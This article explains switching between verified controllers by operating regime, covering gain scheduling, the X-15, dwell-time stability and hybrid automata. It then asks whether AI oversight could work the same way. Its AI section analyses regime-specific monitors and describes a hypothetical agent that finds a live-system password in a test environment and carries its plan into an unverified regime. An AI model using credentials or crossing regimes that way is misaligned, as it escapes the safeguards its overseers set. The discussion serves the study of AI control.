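# Switching between separately verified controllers by operating regime, and whether AI oversight can work the same way

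## What does switching controllers by operating regime mean?

Switching controllers by operating regime is a way to control a machine or process that behaves differently under different conditions. Engineers divide the conditions into ranges, called operating regimes. They design a fairly simple controller for each regime, verify it there, and switch controllers as the conditions change. A controller designed and verified for only one regime is called a local controller. The best-known version of the method is gain scheduling, which originated in flight control. Leith and Leithead, in *Appropriate Realisation of MIMO Gain-Scheduled Controllers*, describe it as now common wherever a system has to perform well over a broad range of conditions.

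AI systems raise a similar problem. The same language model may answer a homework question and then edit a company's live database. No single set of rules and checks suits both tasks, because one strict enough for the database would make the homework help nearly useless. Whether people can oversee such a system regime by regime, as they control an aircraft, depends on how the engineering method works and what assumptions it relies on.

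### Feedback, state and stability

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) defines feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. An aircraft and its autopilot are one example. A gyroscope measures how fast the nose is rising or falling, and the autopilot turns that measurement into a command to the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The gyroscope then measures the resulting motion. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands, and engineers call the thing under control (here the aircraft) the plant. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future commands and disturbances, determines what it will do next. For pitching motion, these include speed, altitude, the angle of the nose, how fast that angle is changing, and the angle at which the wing meets the air.

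An aircraft in level flight is stable if, after a gust, it returns to level flight and stays near it. Feedback can stabilise an unstable system or destabilise a stable one. Åström and Murray warn that badly applied feedback causes oscillation or even runaway behaviour. A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts. If the gain is too high, the controller pushes the nose past level, reacts to the overshoot, and pushes it too far the other way.

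The full equations of an aircraft are nonlinear, so doubling the elevator movement, for example, may not double the response. Linearization replaces these equations with a straight-line approximation around one steady condition, such as level flight at a given speed and altitude. If x stands for small deviations from that condition and u for small control movements, the approximation has the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu. A is a table of numbers that describes how the deviations evolve on their own, and B describes how the controls change them. When A and B are constant, engineers have simple and complete tests for stability. However, Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* points out that the approximation may hold only very close to the steady condition.

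### An elevator at two speeds

The force that an aircraft's elevator produces at a given angle is proportional to dynamic pressure, q = ½ρV², where ρ is air density and V is speed. At an altitude where the density is 1 kilogram per cubic metre, the dynamic pressure is 5,000 pascals at 100 metres per second and 20,000 pascals at 200 metres per second. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the force from the same elevator movement.

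A very simple controller moves the elevator by K times the error, which is the gap between the pitch rate the pilot commands and the rate the gyroscope measures. The elevator's turning effect is proportional to q, so the error shrinks at a rate of cqK per second, where c depends on the aircraft's geometry and inertia. If an engineer picks K so that this rate is 2 per second at 100 metres per second, the error falls to about 37% of its initial size in half a second. With the same K at 200 metres per second, the rate is 8 per second.

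Without delays, that would only make the aircraft respond faster. But sensors, computers and hydraulics take time, and a loop of this kind is stable only while the rate multiplied by the delay stays below π/2, or about 1.57. With a total delay of a quarter of a second, the product is 0.5 at the lower speed, well below the limit, and 2 at the higher speed, where the oscillations grow. Cutting K to a quarter at the higher speed brings the product back to 0.5. Using the smaller K at all speeds would also keep the aircraft stable, but at 100 metres per second it would respond four times more slowly than it could.

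So the gain should fall with the square of the speed. That formula leaves a lot out, including the aircraft's own damping and the changes in airflow near the speed of sound. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that the aerodynamic coefficients of the X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, varied substantially with Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) and with the wing's angle to the air. Engineers therefore usually work from tables of separate designs.

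### How engineers build the set of controllers

The details of the procedure vary, but Leith and Leithead's survey and Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Gain Scheduling*, give the same outline.

1. Choose a scheduling variable, the measured quantity that decides which controller or setting applies. It has to track the changes in the plant's behaviour. Dynamic pressure does this for the elevator, while altitude alone would miss the effect of speed. The choice typically rests on physical insight.
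2. Divide the operating range. For an aircraft this usually means a grid of speeds and altitudes, with a linearized model at each point.
3. Design a local controller for each model and check it there, treating the scheduling variable as if it were constant.
4. Join the local controllers. Engineers either interpolate between neighbouring designs or switch to the closest one, and then test the whole, mostly in simulation.

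Interpolating between controllers can give the wrong gain at speeds between the design points. Suppose the engineer has designed the elevator controller only at 100 and 200 metres per second, with gains of 1 and 0.25. Linear interpolation gives a gain of 0.625 at 150 metres per second. The right value is (100/150)², or 0.444, so the interpolated controller is about 41% too strong. Adding a third design at 150 reduces the largest error to about 13%. Leith and Leithead found few theoretical results to support linear interpolation, and they report that in practice designers add local controllers until performance between the design points is acceptable.

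Two engineers can also start from the same local designs and build controllers that behave differently, because the local designs do not specify how the combined controller should act away from its steady conditions. In work on wind turbines, Leith and Leithead found that a poor choice when combining the designs could eliminate all the benefit of scheduling. Shamma and Athans argue in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants* that, without further analysis, a global controller assembled from local designs is not guaranteed to perform well or even to be stable, because controllers that are each stable in their own regime can be unstable in combination.

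### Gain scheduling, LPV control and hybrid systems

Gain scheduling means adjusting a controller's settings according to a scheduling variable. Usually the settings vary smoothly, as the elevator gain does with speed. Some authors extend the term to switching. Frank (2018), for example, in *Control Theory Tutorial*, applies it to a sequence of individual controllers, each used when the system is in the matching operating region.

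In linear parameter-varying (LPV) control, the designer starts from a linear model whose coefficients depend on a parameter θ, dx/dt = A(θ)x + B(θ)u. θ changes over time, and sensors can measure it, but its future values are unknown. The designer then looks for one controller, also dependent on θ, that works for the whole permitted range. Bernhardsson and Åström present a result showing that if a certain matrix inequality has a solution, the system is stable for every path that θ takes within a stated bound. A computer can search for the solution and obtain the controller along with it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a design that fails it may still be stable, which is a large part of why engineers find such guarantees conservative.

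The LPV model fits an aircraft imperfectly. It fits best when θ comes from outside the system, like air temperature, but an aircraft's speed is part of its own state. Moving the elevator changes the speed, which in turn changes the elevator's effect. Leith and Leithead note that this interaction makes the analysis harder than when the system cannot affect θ.

A hybrid system evolves continuously within a mode and jumps between modes. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes smoothly while the heater is either on or off. An autopilot with separate modes for holding altitude and for landing is a larger example. Unlike a model of a smoothly varying schedule, a model of a hybrid system has to include the rule for each jump and what happens to the state when the jump occurs. The categories overlap in practice, because an autopilot may schedule its gains smoothly within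 each mode and still jump between modes.

### From air data to adaptive control

Autopilots were already mass-produced in the Second World War, and Siemens alone had made 35,000 by its end (Åström and Kumar, 2014, *Control*). Supersonic flight then widened the range of speeds and altitudes that one autopilot had to handle. By 1960, most operational supersonic aircraft changed their autopilot settings in a predetermined way based on measurements of the surrounding air, according to Gregory's *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*.

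Gregory, a US Air Force officer, was not satisfied with using a schedule. It required detailed aerodynamic knowledge of the aircraft and reliable air measurements over the entire flight range. It took a long time to calculate and had to be confirmed by flight tests, and even an ordinary change, such as a larger tail fin, meant more testing and adjustment. Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane, would fly where no air data were available and had to work on its first flight. The Air Force had therefore begun a programme in 1956 on "self-adaptive" controllers, which measured their own performance and needed no schedule. One of them, the MH-96, kept raising its gain until signs of instability appeared and then reduced it.

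The MH-96 adaptive controller flew on one of the three X-15s. Pilots generally rated that aircraft as good as the other two or better, according to Dydek and colleagues. On 15 November 1967, the aircraft had an electrical disturbance, went into a spin and then dived. During the dive, the controller fell into an oscillation and could not bring the nose out of the dive, and the aircraft broke up, killing the pilot. Dydek and colleagues reproduced many, but not all, of these events by simulating an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The replacement they designed adds an adaptive correction to a schedule of local controllers computed at several steady flight conditions.

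The crash does not show that scheduling is better, because both approaches depend on the aircraft being roughly what its designers assumed. A schedule based on Mach number and altitude includes no measurement of a damaged control surface, so it would have kept supplying settings for a healthy aircraft.

Shamma and Athans introduced the LPV framework in 1988 to analyse gain schedules mathematically. The survey *Research on gain scheduling* (*Automatica*, 2000) takes early examples from flight control and car engines. By then, LPV methods had become a main line of research alongside designs based on linearization. According to *Adaptive Control for Hypersonic Vehicles* (2025), heating, changing air density and a flexible structure still make it extremely difficult for a single controller to perform well across such a vehicle's range.

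### Why engineers divide the problem

The approach is appealing largely because engineers already know how to solve the local problems. A linear model around one flight condition is simple enough to analyse thoroughly, and the number of conditions to check is finite. Leith and Leithead add that safety certification often relies on linear methods, and that developing new certification procedures for nonlinear designs could be prohibitively expensive.

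A single fixed controller has to be safe in the worst regime, which makes it too cautious elsewhere. Bernhardsson and Åström show this with an industrial valve whose flow responds much more sharply at some openings than at others. Without scheduling, the loop is either too slow or unstable. This caution is sometimes acceptable, as in the other two X-15s, which flew with fixed gains. It becomes a problem when conditions vary widely and performance matters.

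None of this shows that a given problem can be split into local ones. Leith and Leithead acknowledge that few results directly address this question. They base their case on long practical success and on theory for favourable conditions, mainly slow change. For instance, conventional designs assume that airspeed varies slowly. In *Gain-Scheduled Control*, Leith and Leithead aim to relax this assumption for aircraft in aggressive manoeuvres.

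### The same question for AI systems

For AI, the proposal would be to verify a separate set of safeguards for each kind of situation and switch between them as the situation changes. Some deployed systems already do this in part. The parts of a switched control system correspond roughly to those of AI oversight as follows.

| In control engineering | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Plant, such as an aircraft | AI system, with its tools and users |
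| Operating regime, such as a band of speeds | Kind of use, such as tutoring or work on a live database |
| Local controller | Regime-specific monitor or policy |
| Scheduling variable, such as airspeed | Detected context |
| Air-data sensor and selection rule | Regime detector: a rule or classifier that labels the context |
| Stability | No agreed counterpart; a limit on harmful actions is one candidate |

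A monitor watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. A policy here is a rule about what the system may do, although in machine learning the word often means the rule by which a system picks its actions. For example, the policy for an AI agent that writes software might allow it to delete files freely in a test environment, while a monitor samples its logs. On a live system, the policy might require a person's approval for any deletion, while the monitor examines every command before it runs. Enforced permissions limit the damage even when nobody has noticed anything wrong, whereas a monitor helps only if it detects the problem and something then acts on the alarm.

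Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between control, which operates before or during use and aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which works after the fact or at the level of management. The two distinctions do not coincide, because a monitor that blocks a command in real time is control in their sense, while one that stores records for later review is oversight. They also argue that control requires a known system, enough feedback from it, and either clearly defined limits or immediate human judgement. Aviation meets these requirements partly by letting crews use automatic flight guidance only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather conditions.

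AI systems fit these requirements less well. An instrument can measure airspeed, but a classifier has to infer labels such as "medical question" or "live system", often from text written by a user who may prefer a different label. Nobody has an equation for a language model comparable to dx/dt = Ax + Bu, so a local check usually means good results on a sample of tasks, with no proof that covers the tasks in between. An agent can also easily cross a boundary in the middle of a job. It may begin in a test environment, find a password for the live system, and carry its plan and half-finished commands into a regime whose safeguards nobody verified from that starting point.

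## When do separately stable controllers stay stable under switching?

Switching between separately stable controllers can be stable or unstable, depending on both the controllers and the switching pattern. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes the problem of determining whether a system is stable under every possible switching pattern from the problem of finding how long it must stay in each mode for switching to preserve stability.

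### Two stable controllers that diverge together

The standard counterexample has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which measure deviations from the desired condition. Under controller 1 the state follows dx/dt = A₁x, and under controller 2 it follows dx/dt = A₂x, where

A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1].

The semicolons separate rows, so under controller 1, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −100x₁ − x₂. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The imaginary part makes the state circle the origin at 31.6 radians per second, or about five times a second. The real part, −1, makes deviations shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵗ, so either controller on its own brings the state to zero.

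Apart from the shrinking, however, controller 1 moves the state clockwise around an ellipse on which 10x₁² + x₂² is constant. This ellipse is √10 (about 3.16) times as tall as it is wide. Controller 2 moves the state clockwise around the same ellipse laid on its side, on which x₁² + 10x₂² is constant. Under either controller, a state that starts at the point of its ellipse closest to the origin moves away from the origin for a quarter turn, which takes 0.05 seconds. The shrinking removes only 5% in that time, so the distance from the origin grows by a factor of 3.16 × 0.95, or about 3.0. If the same controller stays on, the next quarter turn brings the state back toward the origin.

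A badly chosen switching rule prevents that return. Suppose the system uses controller 2 whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign (the first and third quadrants) and controller 1 otherwise. The system then switches each time the state reaches the far end of one ellipse, which is the near end of the other.

| Quadrant | Controller | State at the start | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | (0, 1) | (3.0, 0) |
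| Fourth | 1 | (3.0, 0) | (0, −9.1) |
| Third | 2 | (0, −9.1) | (−27.2, 0) |
| Second | 1 | (−27.2, 0) | (0, 82) |

One revolution takes 0.2 seconds and multiplies the distance by about 82. After one second the distance has grown by a factor of about four billion, although each controller has behaved exactly as its verification predicted.

If the two controllers swap quadrants, each quarter turn runs from the far end of an ellipse to the near end. The distance then falls to 30% of its previous value every 0.05 seconds, far faster than under either controller alone. The local verification does not distinguish between the two switching rules.

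### Stable at every fixed value, unstable when the value moves

Gain scheduling can fail in a similar way without any abrupt switch. MathWorks' *Gain-Scheduled LQG Controller* reproduces an example that Shamma and Athans published in 1992. The plant behaves like a weight on a spring whose stiffness varies:

d²x/dt² + 0.2 dx/dt + (1 + θ/2)x = u.

Here x is the position, u is the controller's force, and θ is a parameter between −1 and 1. The controller continuously adjusts its settings to the current value of θ. At every fixed θ, the system responds to a sudden change of command in less than a second and without overshoot. But when θ varies as cos(2t), the response oscillates with growing amplitude. The controller has the exact value of θ throughout, so faulty measurement is not the cause.

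The spring has little damping, and the controller cancels the resulting oscillation at each fixed θ, but this cancellation depends on θ staying constant. Bernhardsson and Åström add that the system is unstable when θ varies this way even without feedback. The spring stiffens and softens twice in each natural oscillation, which adds energy much as a child pumps a swing. By the usual approximation, this pumping makes the oscillation grow at a rate of 0.125 per second, while the damping reduces it at only 0.1 per second.

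θ completes a cycle in 3.1 seconds, which is fast compared with the spring's own oscillation, which takes about 10 seconds to fall to 37% of its size. An engineer might well misjudge θ as slow by comparing its cycle with the settling time of the controlled system, which is under one second.

MathWorks also shows a good response with θ = cos(0.02t), but that simulation lasts only 10 seconds. θ moves from 1 to 0.98 in that time, so the simulation hardly tests a moving parameter. A theorem gives better support for slow scheduling. In *Stability and Robustness of Slowly Time-Varying Linear Systems*, Shamma and Athans describe the basic version as well known. A system that is stable with its parameters frozen at each moment's values is also stable when they vary slowly enough.

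Shamma and Athans (1991), in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants*, extended this result to gain-scheduled systems with modelling errors. Their conditions also preserve performance and robustness (the ability to tolerate such errors). The proof has three steps:

1. Divide time into intervals of length T and treat the system as constant within each one.
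2. Make T long enough for the frozen system's decay to outweigh any temporary growth, like the threefold growth in the two-matrix example.
3. Limit how far the system can drift during T, so that the error from treating it as constant does not use up the remaining decay.

The resulting condition is K ≤ (β − η)²/(8K₁ ln M). K measures how fast the system's coefficients change, β is the decay rate that the frozen systems share, and η is any positive rate below β. K₁ and M measure how much the state can grow before it decays. If K₁ and M stay fixed, halving the gap between β and η cuts the permitted speed of change to a quarter. Local designs that settle slowly therefore allow only very slow changes in the operating condition.

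That theorem covers parameters that come from outside the system. *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems* (Shamma and Athans, 1988) treats two harder cases, a nonlinear plant scheduled on a planned trajectory and one scheduled on its own output. In that analysis, the scheduling variable has to vary slowly and capture the plant's nonlinearities, and the planned commands must not excite behaviour that the model leaves out. Even then the stability is local, holding only for states near the planned ones. A later journal article, *Analysis of gain scheduled control for nonlinear plants* (Shamma and Athans, 1990), covers the same subject.

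Leith and Leithead found a serious limitation in the 1990 result for scheduling on the plant's output. Its conditions generally confine that output to a small region around one operating point, whereas a schedule is meant to cover a wide range of them. They also report that engineers often cite slow-variation theorems to justify a design but rarely work out how slow the variation has to be, perhaps because the quantities involved are hard to evaluate. Keeping more of the robustness of the system's frozen versions requires slower variation, and the scheduled system keeps all of it only in the limit of no variation.

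Engineers follow the rule of thumb "schedule on a slow variable". Shamma and Athans (1992), in *Gain Scheduling: Potential Hazards and Possible Remedies*, argue that the usual design procedure makes this restriction unavoidable, and they propose reformulating the procedure so that designers can eventually drop the restriction. Any replacement for the rule must set a limit on how fast the scheduling variable can change, and the main tool for finding that limit is the Lyapunov function.

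### One Lyapunov function for every mode

A Lyapunov function V(x) is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target condition and positive everywhere else. If it steadily decreases along every path of the system, the system settles. For linear systems the usual choice is V = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables, where P is a symmetric matrix of weights. When the state follows dx/dt = Aᵢx, V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ)x.

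The simplest proof for a switched system uses the same P in every mode:

P > 0 and AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ < 0 for every mode i.

For matrices, "> 0" means that xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero x, and "< 0" means that the corresponding expression is negative. If such a P exists, V decreases whichever controller is in use, so no switching pattern can make the system diverge. A computer can search for P directly. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) caution in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that the standard search methods may become ineffective as the number of modes grows.

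The two matrices above have no common Lyapunov function of any kind, because one switching rule makes them diverge. To see how much more damping they would need, we can replace each −1 on the diagonals with −a and try V = x₁² + x₂². Then dV/dt is −2a(x₁² + x₂²) − 180x₁x₂ under controller 1, and the same with +180 under controller 2. Both expressions are always negative only if a is greater than 45. No other quadratic function does better, because turning the axes by 90 degrees swaps the two matrices. But a direct calculation of the worst possible switching pattern shows that it stops diverging once a exceeds about 29. For values of a between about 29 and 45, the system is therefore stable under every switching pattern, although no common quadratic function can prove it.

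Lin and Antsaklis give another such pair, [0, 1; −0.06, −1] and [0, 1; −1.94, −1]. The pair has no common quadratic Lyapunov function, but a function assembled from several quadratic pieces proves that it is stable under arbitrary switching. They also cite a theorem that every linear system with this kind of stability has some common Lyapunov function, possibly one whose level curves are polygons. So a failed search for a common P does not show that a system is unstable.

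Some families of matrices are certain to have a common quadratic function. Matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference, are one example. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse prove a broader result in *Stability of switched systems*. Their condition guarantees a change of coordinates in which every matrix has only zeros below its diagonal, and for a finite set of matrices an engineer can check the condition in a finite number of steps. But almost any small change in the matrices breaks the condition, even though the stability itself survives small changes. Engineers know their plants only approximately, so they can seldom rely on it. A general shortcut is also unlikely. Shorten and colleagues review results showing that some versions of the stability question are NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for them is known, and that others are undecidable,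 which means that no algorithm can answer every case.

The main drawback of this proof is that it requires stability even under switching patterns that may never occur. An aircraft cannot alternate between 100 and 200 metres per second twenty times a second. An engineer who relies on a common Lyapunov function may have to weaken or reject a good controller because of behaviour that the aircraft's inertia rules out.

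### Separate Lyapunov functions and a minimum wait

Engineers can give each mode its own Lyapunov function and limit how often the system switches. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, introduced multiple Lyapunov functions as a tool for such systems. In the version that Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, use, the functions satisfy two inequalities:

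dVᵢ/dt ≤ −2λ₀Vᵢ while mode i is active, and Vᵢ(x) ≤ μVⱼ(x) for all states x and all pairs of modes.

The first sets a minimum rate of decay within a mode. The second limits how much the measured energy can jump at a switch, when one function replaces another, although the state itself does not jump in this model.

During t seconds without a switch, the active function falls at least by the factor e^(−2λ₀t). Each switch can raise the value by a factor of up to μ. After N switches in t seconds,

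V(end) ≤ μᴺ e^(−2λ₀t) V(start).

If the system stays in each mode for at least τ seconds, N is at most t/τ + 1. The decay then outweighs the jumps whenever ln μ/τ < 2λ₀, that is, whenever

τ > ln μ/(2λ₀).

The time τ is the dwell time. For the two matrices, the natural choices are V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂², the quantities that define the two ellipses. Under controller 1,

dV₁/dt = 20x₁(−x₁ + 10x₂) + 2x₂(−100x₁ − x₂) = −20x₁² − 2x₂² = −2V₁,

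and by the same calculation dV₂/dt = −2V₂ under controller 2, so λ₀ = 1. Neither function is ever more than 10 times the other, so μ = 10. A dwell time above ln(10)/2, or 1.15 seconds, therefore guarantees stability. The destabilizing rule switches about 23 times as often, every 0.05 seconds.

The bound of 1.15 seconds is almost exact in this example. Suppose that the system stays with each controller for 23 quarter turns, or 1.142 seconds, and always switches as the state crosses an axis. Each stay then multiplies the distance from the origin by √10 × e^(−1.142), or about 1.009, so the system still diverges, though slowly. The bound is much looser when switches come at random points of the cycle, because the state is then rarely at the worst point of its ellipse.

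A strict minimum wait is often more than stability requires. A system might switch twice in quick succession and then stay in one mode for a long time. Hespanha and Morse therefore limit the number of switches N in every interval of length t:

N ≤ N₀ + t/τₐ.

They call τₐ the average dwell time and N₀ the chatter bound. N₀ is an allowance for bursts of fast switching. If one inserts this limit into the earlier inequality, the result is

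V(end) ≤ μ^(N₀) e^((ln μ/τₐ − 2λ₀)t) V(start).

The exponent is negative when τₐ exceeds ln μ/(2λ₀), so an average dwell time above 1.15 seconds is also enough for the two matrices. The chatter bound affects only the constant multiplying the exponential. Hespanha and Morse prove that if the modes are linear and all stable, and their matrices come from a closed and bounded set, then some finite average dwell time is enough for any chatter bound.

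That constant can matter a great deal to a real machine. With N₀ = 4, the limit permits a full revolution under the destabilizing rule, which takes the state 82 times as far from the target before it settles. The system is still stable under the theorem. But a linear model may hold only near its steady condition, and an excursion of that size could take an aircraft well outside the range where the model holds. Showing that the state stays within safe limits at each switch requires a separate proof.

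*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a wait that guarantees stability as a strict minimum does not guarantee it as an average. It also confirms that the 1999 inequalities can give a longer wait than a strict minimum needs to be. The less cautious tests for a strict minimum require the engineer to know where each mode carries the state over the whole dwell time, and for a nonlinear plant there is often no formula for this. Hespanha and Morse's inequalities need only the rate of change at each state. Della Rossa and Tanwani prove that functions satisfying such inequalities exist for every system that is stable, in a suitably defined sense, under average dwell time.

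Something also has to enforce the limit on switching. A timer can do this, but it may hold the wrong controller in place after conditions have changed. Hespanha and Morse point out that with a nonlinear plant the state can then grow without limit before the timer runs out. They analyse a supervisor that uses hysteresis instead. It runs one model of the plant for each candidate controller and scores each model by its recent prediction errors. It switches only when the current model's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. The average dwell time is then at least ln(1 + h)/(2λm), where m is the number of candidates and λ determines how quickly old errors lose weight in the scores.

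Doubling the number of candidates therefore halves the guaranteed time. An engineer can compensate with a larger h or a longer memory, but either change makes the supervisor slower to drop a controller that no longer fits. The proof allows for bounded noise and disturbances, but it assumes for simplicity that one of the models matches the plant exactly.

A different kind of proof requires no clock. It checks the energy at each switch and depends on where the system is allowed to switch. In the simplest version that Lin and Antsaklis present, the new mode's function must not exceed the old one's at the moment of the switch:

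Vⱼ(x) ≤ Vᵢ(x) wherever the system can go from mode i to mode j.

Branicky proved that a weaker condition is enough to keep the state close to the target. Each time the system re-enters a mode, the value of that mode's energy function must be lower than when the system last left the mode. The value may rise while other modes are active.

Conditions on the state can even certify a switched system whose modes are each unstable on their own. Lin and Antsaklis combine two unstable matrices, [0, 10; 0, 0] and [1.5, 2; −2, −0.5]. Each has a function that decreases in the part of the state space where the switching rule uses that matrix, and a computer search finds a pair of such functions that proves the whole system stable. The guarantee depends entirely on the switching rule, because if a supervisor uses either matrix outside its assigned region, there is no stable mode to fall back on. Proofs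 of this kind are less cautious than those based on a common Lyapunov function only because they also rely on a correct description of where switches can happen.

### A Lyapunov function that changes with the parameter

For a smoothly varying schedule there is no switch to count, so the proof limits the speed of the parameter. The Lyapunov function becomes V = xᵀP(θ)x, with weights that change along with θ. V can now change for two reasons, because the state moves and because the weights do. The condition for stability has a term for each:

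P(θ) > 0 and A(θ)ᵀP(θ) + P(θ)A(θ) + θ̇ dP/dθ < 0,

for every θ in the permitted range and every rate of change θ̇ between −ν and ν.

A(θ) describes the whole system, including the controller. If ν is zero, the last term disappears and the condition only covers fixed values of θ. If there is no limit on ν, P cannot depend on θ, and the condition again requires a common quadratic function. A finite limit on the rate covers the cases in between. Bernhardsson and Åström list both the constant P and the varying P(θ) among the tools for showing that good behaviour at fixed values of θ continues when θ changes slowly.

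The spring from the earlier example shows how this works. With the controller disconnected, let x₁ be the position and x₂ the speed, and choose

V = (1.02 + θ/2)x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + x₂².

This is roughly the spring's energy, with a small extra term so that V decreases even at moments when the weight is not moving. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = [θ̇/2 − 0.2(1 + θ/2)]x₁² − 0.2x₂².

Stiffening a stretched spring adds energy, which is the θ̇/2 term. Damping removes energy, and removes the least when the stiffness is at its minimum of 0.5. The expression in square brackets is negative throughout the range if θ̇ stays below 0.2 per second. The rate stays within this limit when θ = cos(0.02t), where it peaks at 0.02, but exceeds it when θ = cos(2t), where it peaks at 2. Unlike a 10-second simulation, the calculation covers every path within the rate limit, for any length of time.

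The limit is still conservative. With θ = cos(20t), the rate is a hundred times the limit, but the spring still settles because the stiffness changes so quickly that its effects average out within each oscillation. Stiffness changes destabilize this spring when they are in step with its motion, and a limit on speed can exclude those changes only by excluding many harmless ones too. A different choice of P(θ) might permit faster changes, but the engineer has to find it.

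The inequality also has to hold at infinitely many values of θ. With a formula like the one for the spring, an engineer can check them all at once. For a larger system, the engineer may have to check a grid of values and then show separately that the inequality holds between them.

Finally, the limit on the rate must hold for the real system. Engine thrust and drag restrict how quickly an aircraft's speed can change, so a limit on that rate has a physical basis. But damage to a control surface changes the aircraft's behaviour suddenly, so a proof that assumes slow change does not apply at that moment. If θ jumps only occasionally, a dwell-time argument can cover the jumps, with μ as the largest increase in V that a jump can cause.

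### Certificates that a neural network learns

All of these proofs depend on finding suitable functions. For linear modes, a computer can often search for the matrix P. Nonlinear modes are harder. In *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, Huang, Li and Yin (2026) note that polynomial-based methods scale poorly as the number of state variables grows, and they train neural networks to serve as the Lyapunov functions. They say earlier research on neural Lyapunov functions dealt mainly with systems that do not switch.

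Their approach certifies systems in which each kind of switch can happen only in a specified region of the state space. The equation dx/dt = fᵢ(x) describes mode i, and Dᵢⱼ is the region in which the system may go from mode i to mode j. It may also pass through Dᵢⱼ without switching. Away from the target, the learned functions have to satisfy

Vᵢ(x) > 0, ∇Vᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x) < 0, and Vⱼ(x) < Vᵢ(x) throughout Dᵢⱼ.

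The second expression is the rate at which Vᵢ changes along the system's path. Training penalises the networks at sampled states where any of the three conditions fails. A solver called dReal then searches the region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and retrains the networks. The process ends when the solver finds no violation within its numerical tolerance. This result counts as a certificate because the solver covers the whole region, not only the sampled states.

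Huang and colleagues leave out a small ball around the target, where rounding errors cause problems for the solver. Its radius is 0.15 in regions of radius 3, and 0.5 in regions of radius 6. The certificate therefore shows that the state gets close to the target, but not that it converges exactly. The method is also unsuited to arbitrary switching. If the system could switch in both directions at the same state, V₁ would have to be less than V₂ and V₂ less than V₁. Huang and colleagues report that these conflicting requirements push the networks towards similar shapes and stall the training.

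They tested the method on four systems: a pendulum that switches between two levels of damping, a pair of linear modes, and two systems with three modes each. The linear pair is a milder version of the two-matrix example:

A₁ = [−0.2, −2; 1, −0.2] and A₂ = [−0.2, −1; 2, −0.2].

Worst-case switching, which happens at the axes, multiplies the distance from the origin by about 1.13 every quarter turn, so this pair has no common Lyapunov function either. When Huang and colleagues allowed switches only in two small boxes, one for each direction of switching, the program found a valid pair of Lyapunov functions.

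Here, though, a person could have found a certificate by hand. The functions V₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² and V₂ = 2x₁² + x₂² each decrease in their own mode, and in both boxes the new mode's function is smaller than the old mode's. The experiment checks that the method can find a certificate where one exists, but it does not show that a neural network was needed. The system with three nonlinear modes tests that better, since its equations contain products such as s²v and sv³ of its state variables s and v.

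All four systems have only two state variables. Even the standard model of an aircraft's pitching motion, which leaves out altitude, has four, and a schedule for it may have dozens of design points. Dividing each variable's range into 100 steps gives 10,000 cells to check for two variables and 100 million for four. A solver can rule out large blocks of cells at once, so learned certificates may work for larger systems than these, but the experiments provide no evidence about systems of realistic size. The solver also needs the equation fᵢ for every mode to calculate whether Vᵢ decreases.

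## How is a handover between regimes verified?

A stable system can still stray far from its target before it settles, so safety needs a separate proof that the system never enters a forbidden state, such as contact with a wall. In a switched system, this depends on the state at each switch, because a local controller's guarantee holds only from certain starting states. The handover condition is that the switch leaves the system in one of the next controller's starting states.

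### A model that includes the switches

Checking this condition takes a model of the switches as well as of the motion between them. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, represents a hybrid system as a graph, the hybrid automaton, in which each node is a mode and each arrow is a possible switch. Four kinds of condition complete the model:

- An initial condition for each mode lists the states in which the system may start there.
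- A flow condition, usually a differential equation, describes how the state changes within the mode.
- An invariant condition has to stay true for as long as the system remains in the mode.
- A jump condition on each arrow determines when that switch may happen and what values the variables have afterwards.

Henzinger's first example is a thermostat. The temperature x follows dx/dt = −0.1x with the heater off and dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x with it on. The invariant is x ≥ 18 in the off mode and x ≤ 22 in the on mode. The jump conditions allow the heater to switch on once x falls below 19 and off once x rises above 21. They only permit a switch, but an invariant can force one, so the heater may come on at any temperature between 19 and 18 and must come on at 18 if it hasn't already.

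A safety proof has to cover every choice the model permits. That is easy here, because the temperature only falls in the off mode and only rises in the on mode. If it starts at 20 degrees, it cannot leave the range from 18 to 22. The gap between 19 and 21 is a form of hysteresis and sets a minimum dwell time, because cooling from 21 to 19 takes 1.0 unit of time and heating back to 21 takes 0.67.

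Henzinger also models a railway crossing as three automata running together, one each for the train, the gate and the gate's controller. The train signals its approach at 1,000 metres and travels at up to 50 metres per second. The gate takes 10 seconds to close and must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres. The train can reach that point in 19.8 seconds, so the controller has to react within 9.8 seconds. If it takes 12 seconds, the crossing is unsafe even though the train and the gate behave as designed.

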